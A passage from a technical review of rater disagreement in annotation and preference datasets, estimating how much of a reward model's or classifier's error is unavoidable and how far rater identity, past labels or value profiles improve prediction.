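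A simulation shows why the estimates differ. Inoshita generated 100 datasets with seven categories and a true lowest error of 0.261. With three raters per text, the estimate from vote shares was too low by 0.072 on average, NSB was too high by 0.064, and the third estimator was off by 0.001. With five raters, the estimates were off by 0.044, 0.040 and 0.003, respectively.

The 95% confidence intervals around the first two estimates never contained the true value. Those intervals account for chance variation in which texts were sampled, so collecting more texts would only narrow them around the wrong number. The range from the vote-share estimate to the NSB estimate contained the true value every time. However, the simulation favours the third estimator because the artificial data had the mathematical form that this estimator assumes.

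BACE also splits each text's raters into two groups, estimating the floor from one and measuring the classifier's errors on the other, so that the same labels aren't used for both. This worsens the shortage of raters, leaving only about 2.3 per text to estimate the floor. If a classifier still appears to beat the floor, Inoshita treats the result as a sign of a bad estimate, leaked test labels or mismatched grading rather than superhuman performance.

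The next step is to remove noise. GoEmotions has no repeat labels, so BACE assumes that each rater sometimes gives a label unrelated to the text, and it estimates how often from that rater's labels on many texts. In a simulation with about as many raters per text as GoEmotions, it estimated an average noise rate of 0.375 when the true rate was 0.212, so it counts some real disagreement as noise. In one such simulation, the vote-share estimate of the lowest achievable error after noise removal was 0.216, while the true value was 0.373.

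Inoshita therefore claims that at least a certain share of the classifier's error is unavoidable only if this holds for the lowest estimate of the floor, after noise removal, at the cautious end of the confidence interval, and with both the seven and the four categories. Otherwise BACE reports only a range.

The estimated unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, depending on the estimator and the treatment of noise. A value above 1 means the estimated floor was higher than the classifier's error. Other settings for noise removal and other random divisions of the raters lowered the minimum to 0.3375. Inoshita claims only that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable. An interval of the usual width around that minimum would reach down to about 0.32, so the figure is best read as roughly a third.

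The true share of unavoidable error could be much higher than 33%, so the other two thirds aren't necessarily method error. The 33% leaves out error from raters' momentary slips. On raw labels this error is unavoidable too, because a scorer can't predict a slip any better than it can predict which rater it is dealing with. The 33% also starts from the estimator that is biased downwards. We can't tell from the labels how much higher the true share might be.

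The same pattern appeared in other datasets. The unavoidable share was between 0.41 and 0.64 for a classifier of offensive language, and between 0.36 and 0.67 for an irony classifier. Having more raters brings the estimates of the lowest possible error closer together. They were about 0.05 apart in an emotion dataset with 8.5 raters per text, compared with 0.13 for the seven categories of GoEmotions.

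### When the scorer is well below the ceiling

Some scorers are so far below the ceiling that even a rough estimate of it is enough to show the gap. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses street photographs to estimate how safe a place would feel to a pedestrian. To test it, the researchers collected 3,669 ratings of 494 photographs of Huddersfield, England, on a scale from 1 to 5. Two people who rated the same photograph differed by 1.17 points on average.

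Parkinson and colleagues compared the system with the mean rating of each photograph, so they needed to know how reliable those means were. They randomly split each photograph's raters into two halves, averaged the ratings in each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. The average correlation over 2,000 splits was 0.356. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this to a reliability of 0.525 for the full panel.

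They put the reliability of a single rating, meaning the correlation between two people's ratings, at 0.138. With the average of 7.4 ratings per photograph, the formula then gives:

reliability of the mean = (7.4 × 0.138) / (1 + 6.4 × 0.138) ≈ 0.54

The square root of the unrounded value is about 0.74, and Parkinson and colleagues report a ceiling of 0.737. The paper's figures don't agree exactly, since the square root of 0.525 is 0.725, but the difference is too small to matter here. The ratings are also spread unevenly around the average of 7.4 per photograph, with about 64 each for 16 photographs and about 5.5 each for the rest. If the 0.525 mainly describes panels of about 5.5 ratings, the reliability of a single rating is closer to 0.17.

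The system's correlation with the mean ratings was 0.262, about 36% of the ceiling. That percentage overstates the system's performance, because explained variance depends on the square of the correlation. The system explains about 7% of the variance in the mean ratings. Around 46% is unpredictable because each mean comes from so few people, and the remaining 47% is method error. The system captures about 13% of the variance that a perfect predictor could explain.

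Parkinson and colleagues also tested a second version that had scored 44% higher on their benchmark. Its correlation with the local ratings was 0.250, no better than the original's. They suggest that something outside both versions may have limited their accuracy, since two such different systems performed equally well. Rater disagreement can't be that limit, because the ceiling it sets is almost three times as high. The two versions could also exceed 0.26 if combined. Their predictions correlate with each other at only 0.155, so an average of the two, after putting them on the same scale, would correlate with the ratings at about 0.34. The training data is a more likely cause, as Parkinson and colleagues also propose, since both versions learned from just 49 images taken in another country.

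No participant rated the same photograph twice, so the study can't show whether people disagreed about a street or had no firm view of it. The distinction hardly matters for judging this system, because method error is large in both cases.

Method error can also be concentrated in one kind of item, and an overall score may not reveal it. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) studied image generators that write a plan before drawing. An LLM judge, scoring images from 0 to 2, rated those made from a reference description 0.24 higher on average than those made from the generator's own plan (standard error 0.05). Two human annotators who compared images for 40 of the prompts put the difference at 0.03 (standard error 0.11).

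The annotators confirmed the other main comparisons that Xu and colleagues checked with them, so a high overall agreement rate could easily have hidden this discrepancy. The judge was given the same reference description while marking, and the discrepancy may have arisen because it gave higher marks to images that followed that wording. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since the two estimates are only about two standard errors apart. Xu and colleagues followed the human result and claimed only that the two kinds of image were equally good.

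### Dividing a scorer's error into its parts

The procedure below is for a scorer that predicts one random rater's label. It uses R² because two raters per item are enough to estimate its maximum without the bias that affects vote shares.

1. Fix the target, the group of raters, the scorer's input and the metric. Keep the test labels out of the scorer's training data.
2. Have at least two raters, and preferably five or more, label each of several hundred items. About two weeks later, have the same raters label a random selection of their items again without seeing their earlier labels.
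3. Calculate the correlation between different raters' labels on the same item, pooling all pairs of raters. This is the maximum R² for a scorer that doesn't know who is rating.
4. Calculate the correlation between each rater's first and second labels, again pooling all the pairs. This is the maximum R² for a scorer that knows every stable preference of every rater. The amount by which it falls short of 1 is inconsistency, and the amount by which it exceeds the figure from step 3 is stable disagreement.
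5. Calculate the scorer's R² on the same individual labels and subtract it from the figure in step 3. The difference is method error.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on random resamples of the items and the raters, and report a range for each part.
7. If method error is large, change the scorer's input, form and training data one at a time to find the cause.

Suppose a scorer predicts that 80%, 40% and 45% of raters prefer A in the three pairs, where the true shares are 90%, 30% and 60%. As before, raters have settled preferences but report the opposite one time in ten. With enough labels, the correlation would be 0.25 between different raters' labels and 0.625 between one rater's two labels, and the scorer's R² would be 0.19.

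| Part | Share of the variance (R²) | Share of the labels (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the scorer | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| Lost to method error | 0.06 | 6.7% |
| Lost to stable disagreement | 0.375 | 16.7% |
| Lost to inconsistency | 0.375 | 10.0% |

Stable disagreement and inconsistency lower R² by the same amount, but stable disagreement lowers accuracy more, so which matters more depends on the metric. The accuracy column is calculated from the true shares. With real data, a developer could give only a range for accuracy, using the limits from pairwise agreement and from predicting each rater from the others.

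The parts don't correspond exactly to causes. Stable disagreement includes lasting mistakes, like the one about vitamin D, and differences in how people use a scale, such as one rater giving lower marks to everything. Inconsistency includes changes of mind between the two rounds, so a report of the results should state how far apart the rounds were.

The number of repeat labels limits how small a part of the error the procedure can detect. With 300 repeats, a measured self-agreement rate of 82% is accurate to within about four percentage points, or less accurate if a few raters supplied most of the repeats. If the range for method error includes zero, the labels can't show that the scorer is below its ceiling, and the developer needs more labels before attributing the error to either the scorer or the raters.

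## What disagreement looks like in human preference datasets

Developers seldom ask the same person to judge a pair of chatbot answers twice, so most of what researchers know about disagreement over such answers comes from datasets in which several people judged each pair once. These datasets are fairly new. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier public datasets had either one rater per pair or one merged label. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were also available only with merged labels until Zhang and colleagues, with the creators' help, released each rater's labels.

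Agreement rates from the early years of RLHF also need careful interpretation because of how labellers were selected. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that OpenAI chose its labellers by four criteria, one of which was agreement with its own researchers. High agreement among people selected this way is weak evidence about how much ordinary users agree.

### How often raters diverge

Zhang and colleagues call a pair of answers "diverging" if its raters disagree about which answer is better, unless every rater marked a tie or only a slight preference. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 meet this definition.

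These percentages depend on the number of raters and on how divided people are. If 90% of a large group preferred the same answer on every pair, a panel of four would still split on 34% of pairs and a panel of three on 27%. So the 39% doesn't mean people are deeply divided over two requests in five. Some splits are deep, though. Of 500 MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues set aside for testing, 178 were diverging, and in 74 of those each answer had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

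They also report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so opposite strong preferences count far more than a tie against a slight preference. If both raters in each comparison have the same overall distribution of labels, weighted kappa equals the correlation between two raters, which is also the maximum R² for predicting how strongly one random rater prefers A to B. A scorer with an R² of 0.25 on individual MultiPref labels would therefore be close to the maximum. If it predicted the mean of four raters instead, the maximum would be about 0.59, by the Spearman–Brown formula.

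Some related datasets have much higher kappas. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report 0.890 for their own dataset of about 40,000 pairs and 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier set of direct comparisons. But they calculated these after keeping only the three labels that agreed best for each pair and dropping pairs where those three were still far apart. Five raters who split three to two can therefore count as unanimous. A ceiling calculated from the filtered labels would be much too high for predicting how a new rater would judge an answer.

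### Ten causes, as the researchers saw them

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why raters diverged, and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
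| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. The samples are small, so a figure such as 44% could be wrong by ten points or more.

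Raters disagreed about taste when they compared two recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They disagreed about complexity when they compared two explanations of Schrödinger's cat, one of which assumed more knowledge of physics. Errors in the answers could also be hard to spot. For example, when a prompt asked for an efficient way to find a generator of a certain mathematical group, one answer named a method for factoring numbers and the other named a method for listing primes.

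Refusals caused far more disagreement in MultiPref, probably because some of its requests come from a collection written to test whether chatbots are harmless. The mix of causes therefore varies between datasets, depending on what users asked.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference and that error plays a smaller part. They estimate that factors such as length, complexity or different readings of the request influence over 75% of disagreements. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and didn't ask the raters. The three who assigned the causes also often differed, with a kappa of about 0.6 for choosing exactly the same set. The study also has no control group, since the frequencies cover only pairs on which raters disagreed. Chatbot answers often differ in length, and if the answers in 38% of the pairs on which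 raters agreed differed just as visibly, length would be a poor explanation of why people disagreed on the others.

### Which causes could shrink

If the assigned causes are right, clearer requests might remove the disagreements that come from underspecification, and more careful checking might remove those that come from overlooked errors. Together, the two causes affect at most 34% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 46% of HelpSteer2's. Removing all of these disagreements would lower the diverging share from 39% to about 26% in MultiPref and from 24% to about 13% in HelpSteer2. The real reduction would be smaller because some of these pairs have a second cause; for example, raters who agree on what the database user wanted may still disagree about whether the answer is too long.

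A little evidence suggests that context improves labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that LLM annotators produced better labels when they received a written specification of the preference behind each pair. It is unclear whether people would benefit as much.

Disagreements over length and format may not be purely matters of taste, though they look harder to change. The same person may want 53 words about necklaces when reading on a phone and 356 when sitting at a desk. The right level of physics in an explanation of Schrödinger's cat depends on what the reader already knows. A sentence about the user's situation could settle some of these cases, but people would probably still disagree about the refried beans. Disagreements over refusals differ because a company can decide what its chatbot will do without changing what raters prefer.

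All of this concerns labels that developers have yet to collect. All ten causes, including careless mistakes, limit how accurately a scorer can predict the existing labels from the request and the two answers.

### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues next trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, once with majority labels and once with every rater's label. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the answer it scored higher.

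| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters marked a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Diverging, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The models were about as confident on pairs that divided raters as on pairs where raters agreed. They were less confident on ties, so they could detect when two answers had similar appeal, but they failed to detect when people had clear but opposite preferences.

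With so few raters, votes can't always distinguish lopsided pairs from contested ones, because a lopsided pair can split a small panel and a contested one can get a unanimous vote by chance. Suppose half the pairs divide the whole group 90–10 and half divide it 60–40. With four raters per pair, a perfect scorer's average confidence would be 84% on the unanimous pairs and 69% on the split ones. That 15-point gap is half the true difference, but still far larger than the gaps of at most four points in the table.

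Training on every label did fix overconfidence. The majority-trained MultiPref model had an average confidence of 76% but matched individual raters' labels only 66% of the time. The model trained on all the labels had an average confidence of 65% and matched them 65% of the time, but it still couldn't predict which of its choices raters would disagree with.

Developers can also build agreement into the training objective. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models to give larger reward gaps to pairs on which more raters agree. It treats agreement as a rough sign of preference strength. This is reasonable for a group's overall preference but not for the preferences of the people in it, since raters felt strongly about those 74 MultiPref pairs and still disagreed.

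### A reward model that predicts the spread

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, with a mean and a variance, instead of the single number an ordinary reward model gives. The difference between two answers' rewards then also has a distribution, which the model divides into preference labels. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference.

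For example, if the average difference is 1 in favour of A and the standard deviation is also 1, the model predicts that 31% of raters will significantly prefer A and fewer than 1% will significantly prefer B. With the same average and a standard deviation of 3, the figures are 43% and 20%. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs of answers the same difference in reward. During training, the model also allows the two answers' rewards to vary together, because a rater who likes one of two similar answers will probably like the other.

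The researchers tested whether each model could identify pairs with significantly diverging preferences. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a diverging pair as more divisive than one that raters agreed on.

| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
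| Siththaranjan and colleagues' mean and variance model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean and variance model | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Zhang and colleagues' model of the 1–5 scores | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional models identified contested pairs with an AUROC of about 0.65, roughly 0.16 higher than standard models. Part of that gain reflects the low starting point, since the standard models scored slightly below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. An AUROC of 0.65 is still weak, and a developer who used these models to flag contested pairs would also flag many uncontested ones.

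Accuracy hardly changed. This is expected from the theory, because knowing that people split 60–40 on a pair doesn't change the best single guess. A distributional model is useful for a developer who wants to treat contested pairs differently, for instance by leaving them out of training.

LLM judges, like standard reward models, often pick a winner even when raters disagree. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner for 74% of diverging pairs and 73% of agreed ones. It also favored certain types of answers. When one answer complied and the other refused, it chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For underspecified requests, it gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to answers that asked what the user meant.

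Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive requests from benchmarks that use LLM judges. They ranked the requests in one benchmark, WildBench, by predicted divisiveness and read the top 50. For 21 of them, some chatbots had complied and others had refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the ones that complied. Removing such requests would stop the benchmark from penalising a cautious chatbot for its refusal policy. It would also raise the highest accuracy possible given rater disagreement, so a scorer's accuracy would go up even if the scorer had not improved.

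### Predicting how a group divides

Reward models can also do badly at predicting how a group's preferences split. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three annotators guess, for each of 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The correlation between the average guess and the predictions of a popular open reward model was 0.802 for the 44 requests with a single correct answer and 0.572 for the 106 with several. The model did about as well on answers that were paraphrases of each other as on answers that clearly differed.

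Disagreement alone can't explain the drop, because a perfect scorer for this target would be exactly right even on a closely divided pair. The drop must come from the reward model or from the annotators' guesses, which are a weakness because nobody polled the ten people.

The remedy that Padmakumar and colleagues tried is a margin, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on how far a pair's votes lean one way:

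margin = |votes for A − n/2| / (n/2)

With ten votes, a unanimous pair gets a margin of 1, an 8–2 split gets 0.6 and an even split gets 0. Training subtracts the margin from the reward gap before it calculates the penalty. If the gap is 1, the penalty is 0.69 for a unanimous pair and 0.31 for an evenly split one, so training pushes harder to separate answers when the votes agree. An LLM cast the votes by judging each pair ten times, so they may reflect the randomness of one model more than the range of human opinion.

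With the margin, the correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 for requests with several correct answers and stayed at about 0.80 for the others. The largest gains were on two datasets that the reward model wasn't trained on, where the correlation for requests with several correct answers rose from 0.251 to 0.384. That result comes from 34 pairs, and performance fell on two of the four training datasets, so the method looks promising at best.

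In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to 50 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They compared the average ratings with scores from reward models and LLM judges. The correlations were lower when they looked only at answers of similar quality, or only at the answers on which people disagreed most.

Jiang and colleagues read this as poor calibration on contested answers. But some of the drop in correlation is a statistical effect. When the answers in a test are about equally good, any scorer has less variation to predict, and chance errors in the average ratings matter more. Selecting for disagreement has a similar effect because the most contested answers tend to have similar averages. For example, an answer whose ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5 has an average of 3. To show that the scorers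 are worse on contested answers, Jiang and colleagues would need to compare each correlation with the highest one possible on the same subset.

### Human agreement and scorer accuracy on the same data

Only a few recent studies report both human agreement and a scorer's accuracy on the same data, and the two figures are often measured against different targets. For example, in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of long LLM-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The scorer, a model that writes a separate marking rubric for each request, chose the report the majority preferred 65.7% of the time.

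Lv and colleagues call the 71.4% "a practical upper bound" and conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. But the 71.4% is how often one expert matches another, and the scorer had to match the majority of three experts. The ceiling for that task could be anywhere from 71% to 92%. It would be 71% if experts in general were unanimous on 43% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 92% if they split about 83–17 on every pair.

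So the figure they use as an upper bound is the lowest value the ceiling could have. The scorer is between 6 and 26 points below the ceiling, with a margin of error of about 4 points because of the test set's size. Method error would then account for between a sixth and three quarters of its mistakes. Their conclusion may still be right, but these numbers don't establish it.

The comparison is closer to fair for Zhang and colleagues' reward models, because these were graded on individual raters' labels. If the choice between A and B had the same kappa as the strength of preference, the accuracy ceiling would be between 63% and 76% for MultiPref and between 69% and 81% for HelpSteer2. Their most accurate models scored 66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 model is probably a little below its ceiling, and the MultiPref model could be anywhere from very close to its ceiling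 to ten points below it. The conversion from kappa to accuracy is rough, since weighted kappa also counts ties and strength of preference.

The clearest matched comparison of people and models is *IsoVRBench* (2026), which tests nine reward models on pairs of generated videos that differ because of a known intervention, such as fewer generation steps. People judged 45 pairs for each intervention, and the researchers scored their answers in the same way as the models'. People scored between 84% and 100% and beat the best model on every intervention. People judging the same two videos are also predictors, so the ceiling on accuracy is at least as high as their scores. The gap between people and the best model is therefore method error, although on two of the interventions it was small enough to be due to chance.

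Agreement was lower on other pairs in the same study. When people compared videos from three trained generators, two raters agreed only 59.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.18. No scorer could be expected to match a random rater on more than about 72% of those comparisons.

Errors on hard benchmark items can also come from the reward models themselves. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) examined 50 items from RewardBench, a standard test, that ten leading reward models most often got wrong. Three doctoral students in natural language processing judged each item, and their majority vote matched the official label 98% of the time. Rater disagreement can hardly explain those errors, at least if the target is the judgment of specialists.

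When there is no human agreement figure, a better scorer can help separate method error from rater disagreement. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on people's votes between chatbot answers. On coding requests, a proprietary model predicted the winner 73.9% of the time and a public one 57.3%. The ceiling set by rater disagreement must be at least as high as the better model's expected accuracy, so most of the nearly 17-point gap is method error in the public model. The proprietary model's distance from the ceiling is unknown.

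### What one answer per rater cannot separate

When four raters split two to two on the pair of responses about the gold or silver necklace, and each labels the pair only once, their labels can't show whether they have settled tastes or picked more or less at random. In either case, a researcher who reads the pair will see a large difference in length and attribute the disagreement to it. The claim that most disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 reflects personal preference depends on settled tastes being common.

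A small retest suggests that inconsistent answers are common too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer as before 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% if they had first called it much better and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" labels, which are more predictable but leave out the closer choices.

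The 68.0% retest figure can't be applied to another dataset to work out how much of its disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves. Two different experts agreed on research reports 71.4% of the time, and people who agree with each other that often should agree with themselves at least as often. The two groups judged different material, and with only 75 repeats the retest figure could be off by ten points.

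*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset of 2,582 prompts, each annotated by at least ten people. Having that many raters per prompt gives a much better estimate of how a group divides, but not of how consistent each rater is.

A long record for each rater can help distinguish a lasting preference from a momentary whim without asking the rater to judge the same pair again. The 189 people who labelled MultiPref judged about 225 different pairs each. If one of them picked the shorter answer in 180 of those pairs, whim would be an unlikely explanation.

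## Experiments that tell the scorer who is rating

Researchers can look for stable disagreement without asking anyone to judge the same item twice. They give the scorer the rater's identity, or some of that person's earlier labels, and test whether this improves its predictions of the person's new labels. In the three-pair example, the ceiling for a scorer without information about the rater is 73.3%, so a scorer that reliably got 80% right with that information must have learned something lasting about individuals.

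Most experiments can't meet that standard because nobody knows the ceiling for their data. Instead, they compare the same scorer with and without information about the rater. If the information helps, at least some of the disagreement is stable, but the scorer may still do worse than a perfect scorer without that information.

### What a missing gain can mean

If the information makes no difference, there are several possible reasons, and each has its own check.

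| Possible reason | How to check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters are inconsistent | Ask the same people to label some items again | They repeat their own labels hardly more often than they match each other |
| The information is uninformative | Keep the method and supply something better, such as past labels in place of age and gender | A gain appears |
| The method is weak | Keep the information and change the model, or try a simple rule such as predicting each person's most frequent label | A gain appears |

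Human judges can also help show whether prediction errors come from too little information or from a weak method. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, asked LLMs to predict people's preferences from descriptions of them. The LLMs often disagreed with the real person, but third-party human judges did about as well overall, and did worse than the LLMs on the items where the LLMs were most certain. This suggests that the errors came more from sparse descriptions than from weak models.

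A gain can mislead too, because a scorer given eight of someone's labels also learns what human labels on this task look like in general. To isolate the part of the gain specific to that person, researchers need to compare that scorer with one given eight of somebody else's labels.

### An experiment with another rater's examples

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison on chatbot answers. Its 32 professional annotators compared pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, with "neutral" as a third option. One task concerned helpfulness and the other harmlessness. Each task used 700 conversations and 21 annotators, with three annotators per conversation and 100 judgments per annotator. The annotators later watched replays of their own sessions and explained their choices aloud.

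An LLM then received one, two, four or eight of a person's judgments and predicted that person's choices on 60 other conversations. Some versions also supplied the spoken explanations, a log of clicks and scrolling, or both. He and his colleagues tested four LLMs, for a total of 64 combinations per task. As a control, they took the same LLM's prediction for the same conversation based on another annotator's examples, and compared it with the first person's label.

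| Examples | Harmlessness, own examples | Harmlessness, another's | Helpfulness, own examples | Helpfulness, another's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 45.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

Across all four rows, a person's own examples improved prediction by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, and neither gain appears to be due to chance. So the annotators differ in some stable ways, and an LLM can learn part of these differences from a handful of labels.

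He and colleagues report that the advantage is negligible with one example and grows with more. This is true of harmlessness, but on helpfulness the advantage is about four points from the start and stays there. A small part of this may come from two annotators who seldom chose "neutral". The researchers set the system never to predict "neutral" for them, so it used personal information about these two regardless of the number of examples.

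Adding spoken explanations helped more than adding examples beyond the first four. With the explanations, average accuracy was 50.5% on harmlessness and 53.7% on helpfulness, compared with 48.9% and 50.1% for judgments alone. Better information about the same people raised accuracy, so inconsistency can't have been the only obstacle. But the explanations took about five minutes per item, while the judgment itself took less than one. Click logs took no extra time to collect, but they made the predictions worse.

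The most promising recommendation is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and explanations, which scored 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, against 48.2% and 50.0% with no examples. These scores are probably too high, since He and colleagues picked the set-up after trying 64. When they corrected for the number of comparisons, only three combinations significantly beat the same LLM without examples on harmlessness, and none did on helpfulness.

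### Why the three-person consensus looks so far ahead

He and colleagues also compared their system with the majority label of the three annotators. On conversations that had a majority, that label matched an individual's label 79.8% of the time for harmlessness and 76.7% for helpfulness, compared with 49.0% and 52.7% for the system. Taken at face value, this means the group's opinion predicts a person's label far better than information about that person does.

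But the person being predicted helped to form that consensus. If three annotators split two to one, the majority label matches the labels of two of them, and if they are unanimous, it matches all three. The consensus would therefore have scored at least 67% even if everyone had labelled at random.

Removing the person's own vote changes the picture. On harmlessness the consensus was wrong 20.2% of the time, and it is wrong for exactly one annotator in each two-to-one split, so about 61% of the conversations split that way. Two annotators agree on every unanimous conversation, and one pair in three agrees on a split one:

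agreement between two annotators = 1 − 2 × 0.202 ≈ 0.60

The same calculation gives 0.53 for helpfulness, so one other person's label is right about 53% of the time, compared with about 60% in the previous case. Guessing from both of the other labels, with a coin toss when they differ, is no more accurate.

Even these figures are too high for the full dataset, because they leave out conversations on which all three annotators gave different labels. The system's accuracy falls to 48.0% and 51.0% when those conversations are included, which suggests they make up between 6% and 10% of the total. Agreement across the full dataset would then be roughly 55% for harmlessness and 48% for helpfulness.

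That is enough to estimate a rough ceiling. With three possible labels, a perfect scorer that doesn't know the rater could reach between 55% and 71% on harmlessness and between 48% and 65% on helpfulness. The average set-up is well below the harmlessness range, which means much of its error there comes from the method rather than from not knowing who is rating. The recommended set-up is inside both ranges. The experiment doesn't show any scorer exceeding the ceiling for one that doesn't know the rater.

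Part of the method error comes from the LLMs choosing "neutral" too rarely. The annotators chose it on 44% of harmlessness judgments, while the LLMs without examples chose it on 2% or fewer. Examples raised the LLMs' rate to between 10% and 20%, still far too low. He and colleagues also balanced the examples so that, where possible, half were neutral. This hides how often each annotator says "neutral", which is one of the most useful things to know about them. For the ten annotators who did both tasks, the rate of neutral answers on one correlated at 0.73 with the rate on the other.

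The simple rule of always predicting a person's most frequent label was right 50.2% of the time on harmlessness and 46.4% on helpfulness. Neither result differs significantly from the system's.

He and colleagues put more weight on cases where an annotator departed from the consensus, because predicting the consensus is always wrong there. The system was right on 36.7% of these cases for harmlessness and 36.0% for helpfulness. Guessing at random among the three labels would be right on 33%. The system also departed from the consensus more often when the annotator did. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with another annotator's examples, because the system would do the same without any personal information if it and the annotator found the same conversations difficult.

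### Demographics, past ratings and written values

Past labels are costly to collect, so many researchers have tried describing raters by their age, gender, race and education. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using five existing datasets in which people judged intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment or the safety of a chatbot conversation. They trained an LLM to predict each person's label from the text alone, from the text and four demographic attributes, or from the text and a fixed, arbitrary ID number for that person.

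For raters in the training data, demographics raised accuracy a little on all five tasks, and the ID raised it much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no real difference. For new raters, neither helped. An unfamiliar ID can't help, but demographics should have if the model had learned how, for example, older women tend to judge politeness.

Orlikowski and colleagues then found that the small gain was largest for annotators whose combination of attributes nobody else shared, and that there was no consistent gain for annotators with common combinations. The model had been using combinations such as "non-binary, 40 to 44, white, college degree" to identify individual annotators.

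All the annotators lived in the United States, and four attributes describe a person only roughly. The result also isn't universal, since Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions and IDs made them worse than the text alone. Still, if demographics improve predictions for raters seen in training, that is weak evidence that demographics matter unless the researchers also test on new raters.

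*Annotators vs. Tasks* (2022), a blog post, describes an informal test on GoEmotions in which predictions of the "excitement" label improved when the model was given the rater's ID. The post adds that some raters apply the label more often than others. This disagreement is stable, so an ID can also improve a scorer's predictions when the scorer has learned nothing about the raters' tastes.

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared more kinds of information and always tested on new raters. They gave a trained LLM a person's demographics, some of the person's past ratings, or a "value profile", a short description of the person's values that another LLM had written from those ratings. One profile for a toxicity task included a high tolerance for offensive language. They then measured how much each kind of information lowered the penalty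 on the person's remaining ratings, using the same negative logarithm that reward models minimise.

Past ratings helped most on all four large datasets. Profiles kept more than 70% of that benefit. Demographics added little except in a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology are obviously informative. (In one of the four, the "raters" were moral values and duties rather than people, so the human evidence comes from three.)

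A profile written from past ratings can't contain more information about a person than the ratings do, but the person can read and correct it. The scorer may also not need a separate profile for each person. On the toxicity dataset, sorting raters into two groups by profile kept 60% of the benefit of past ratings, and eight groups did about as well as individual profiles. The groups had almost the same demographic makeup. On the hate-speech and moral-judgment datasets, grouping kept much less of the benefit.

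Past ratings can therefore help predict a new person's ratings, as long as that person supplies a few. This fits the results of Orlikowski and colleagues, whose model was given no information about new people except their demographics or an ID number it had not seen before.

### Personalised reward models on PRISM

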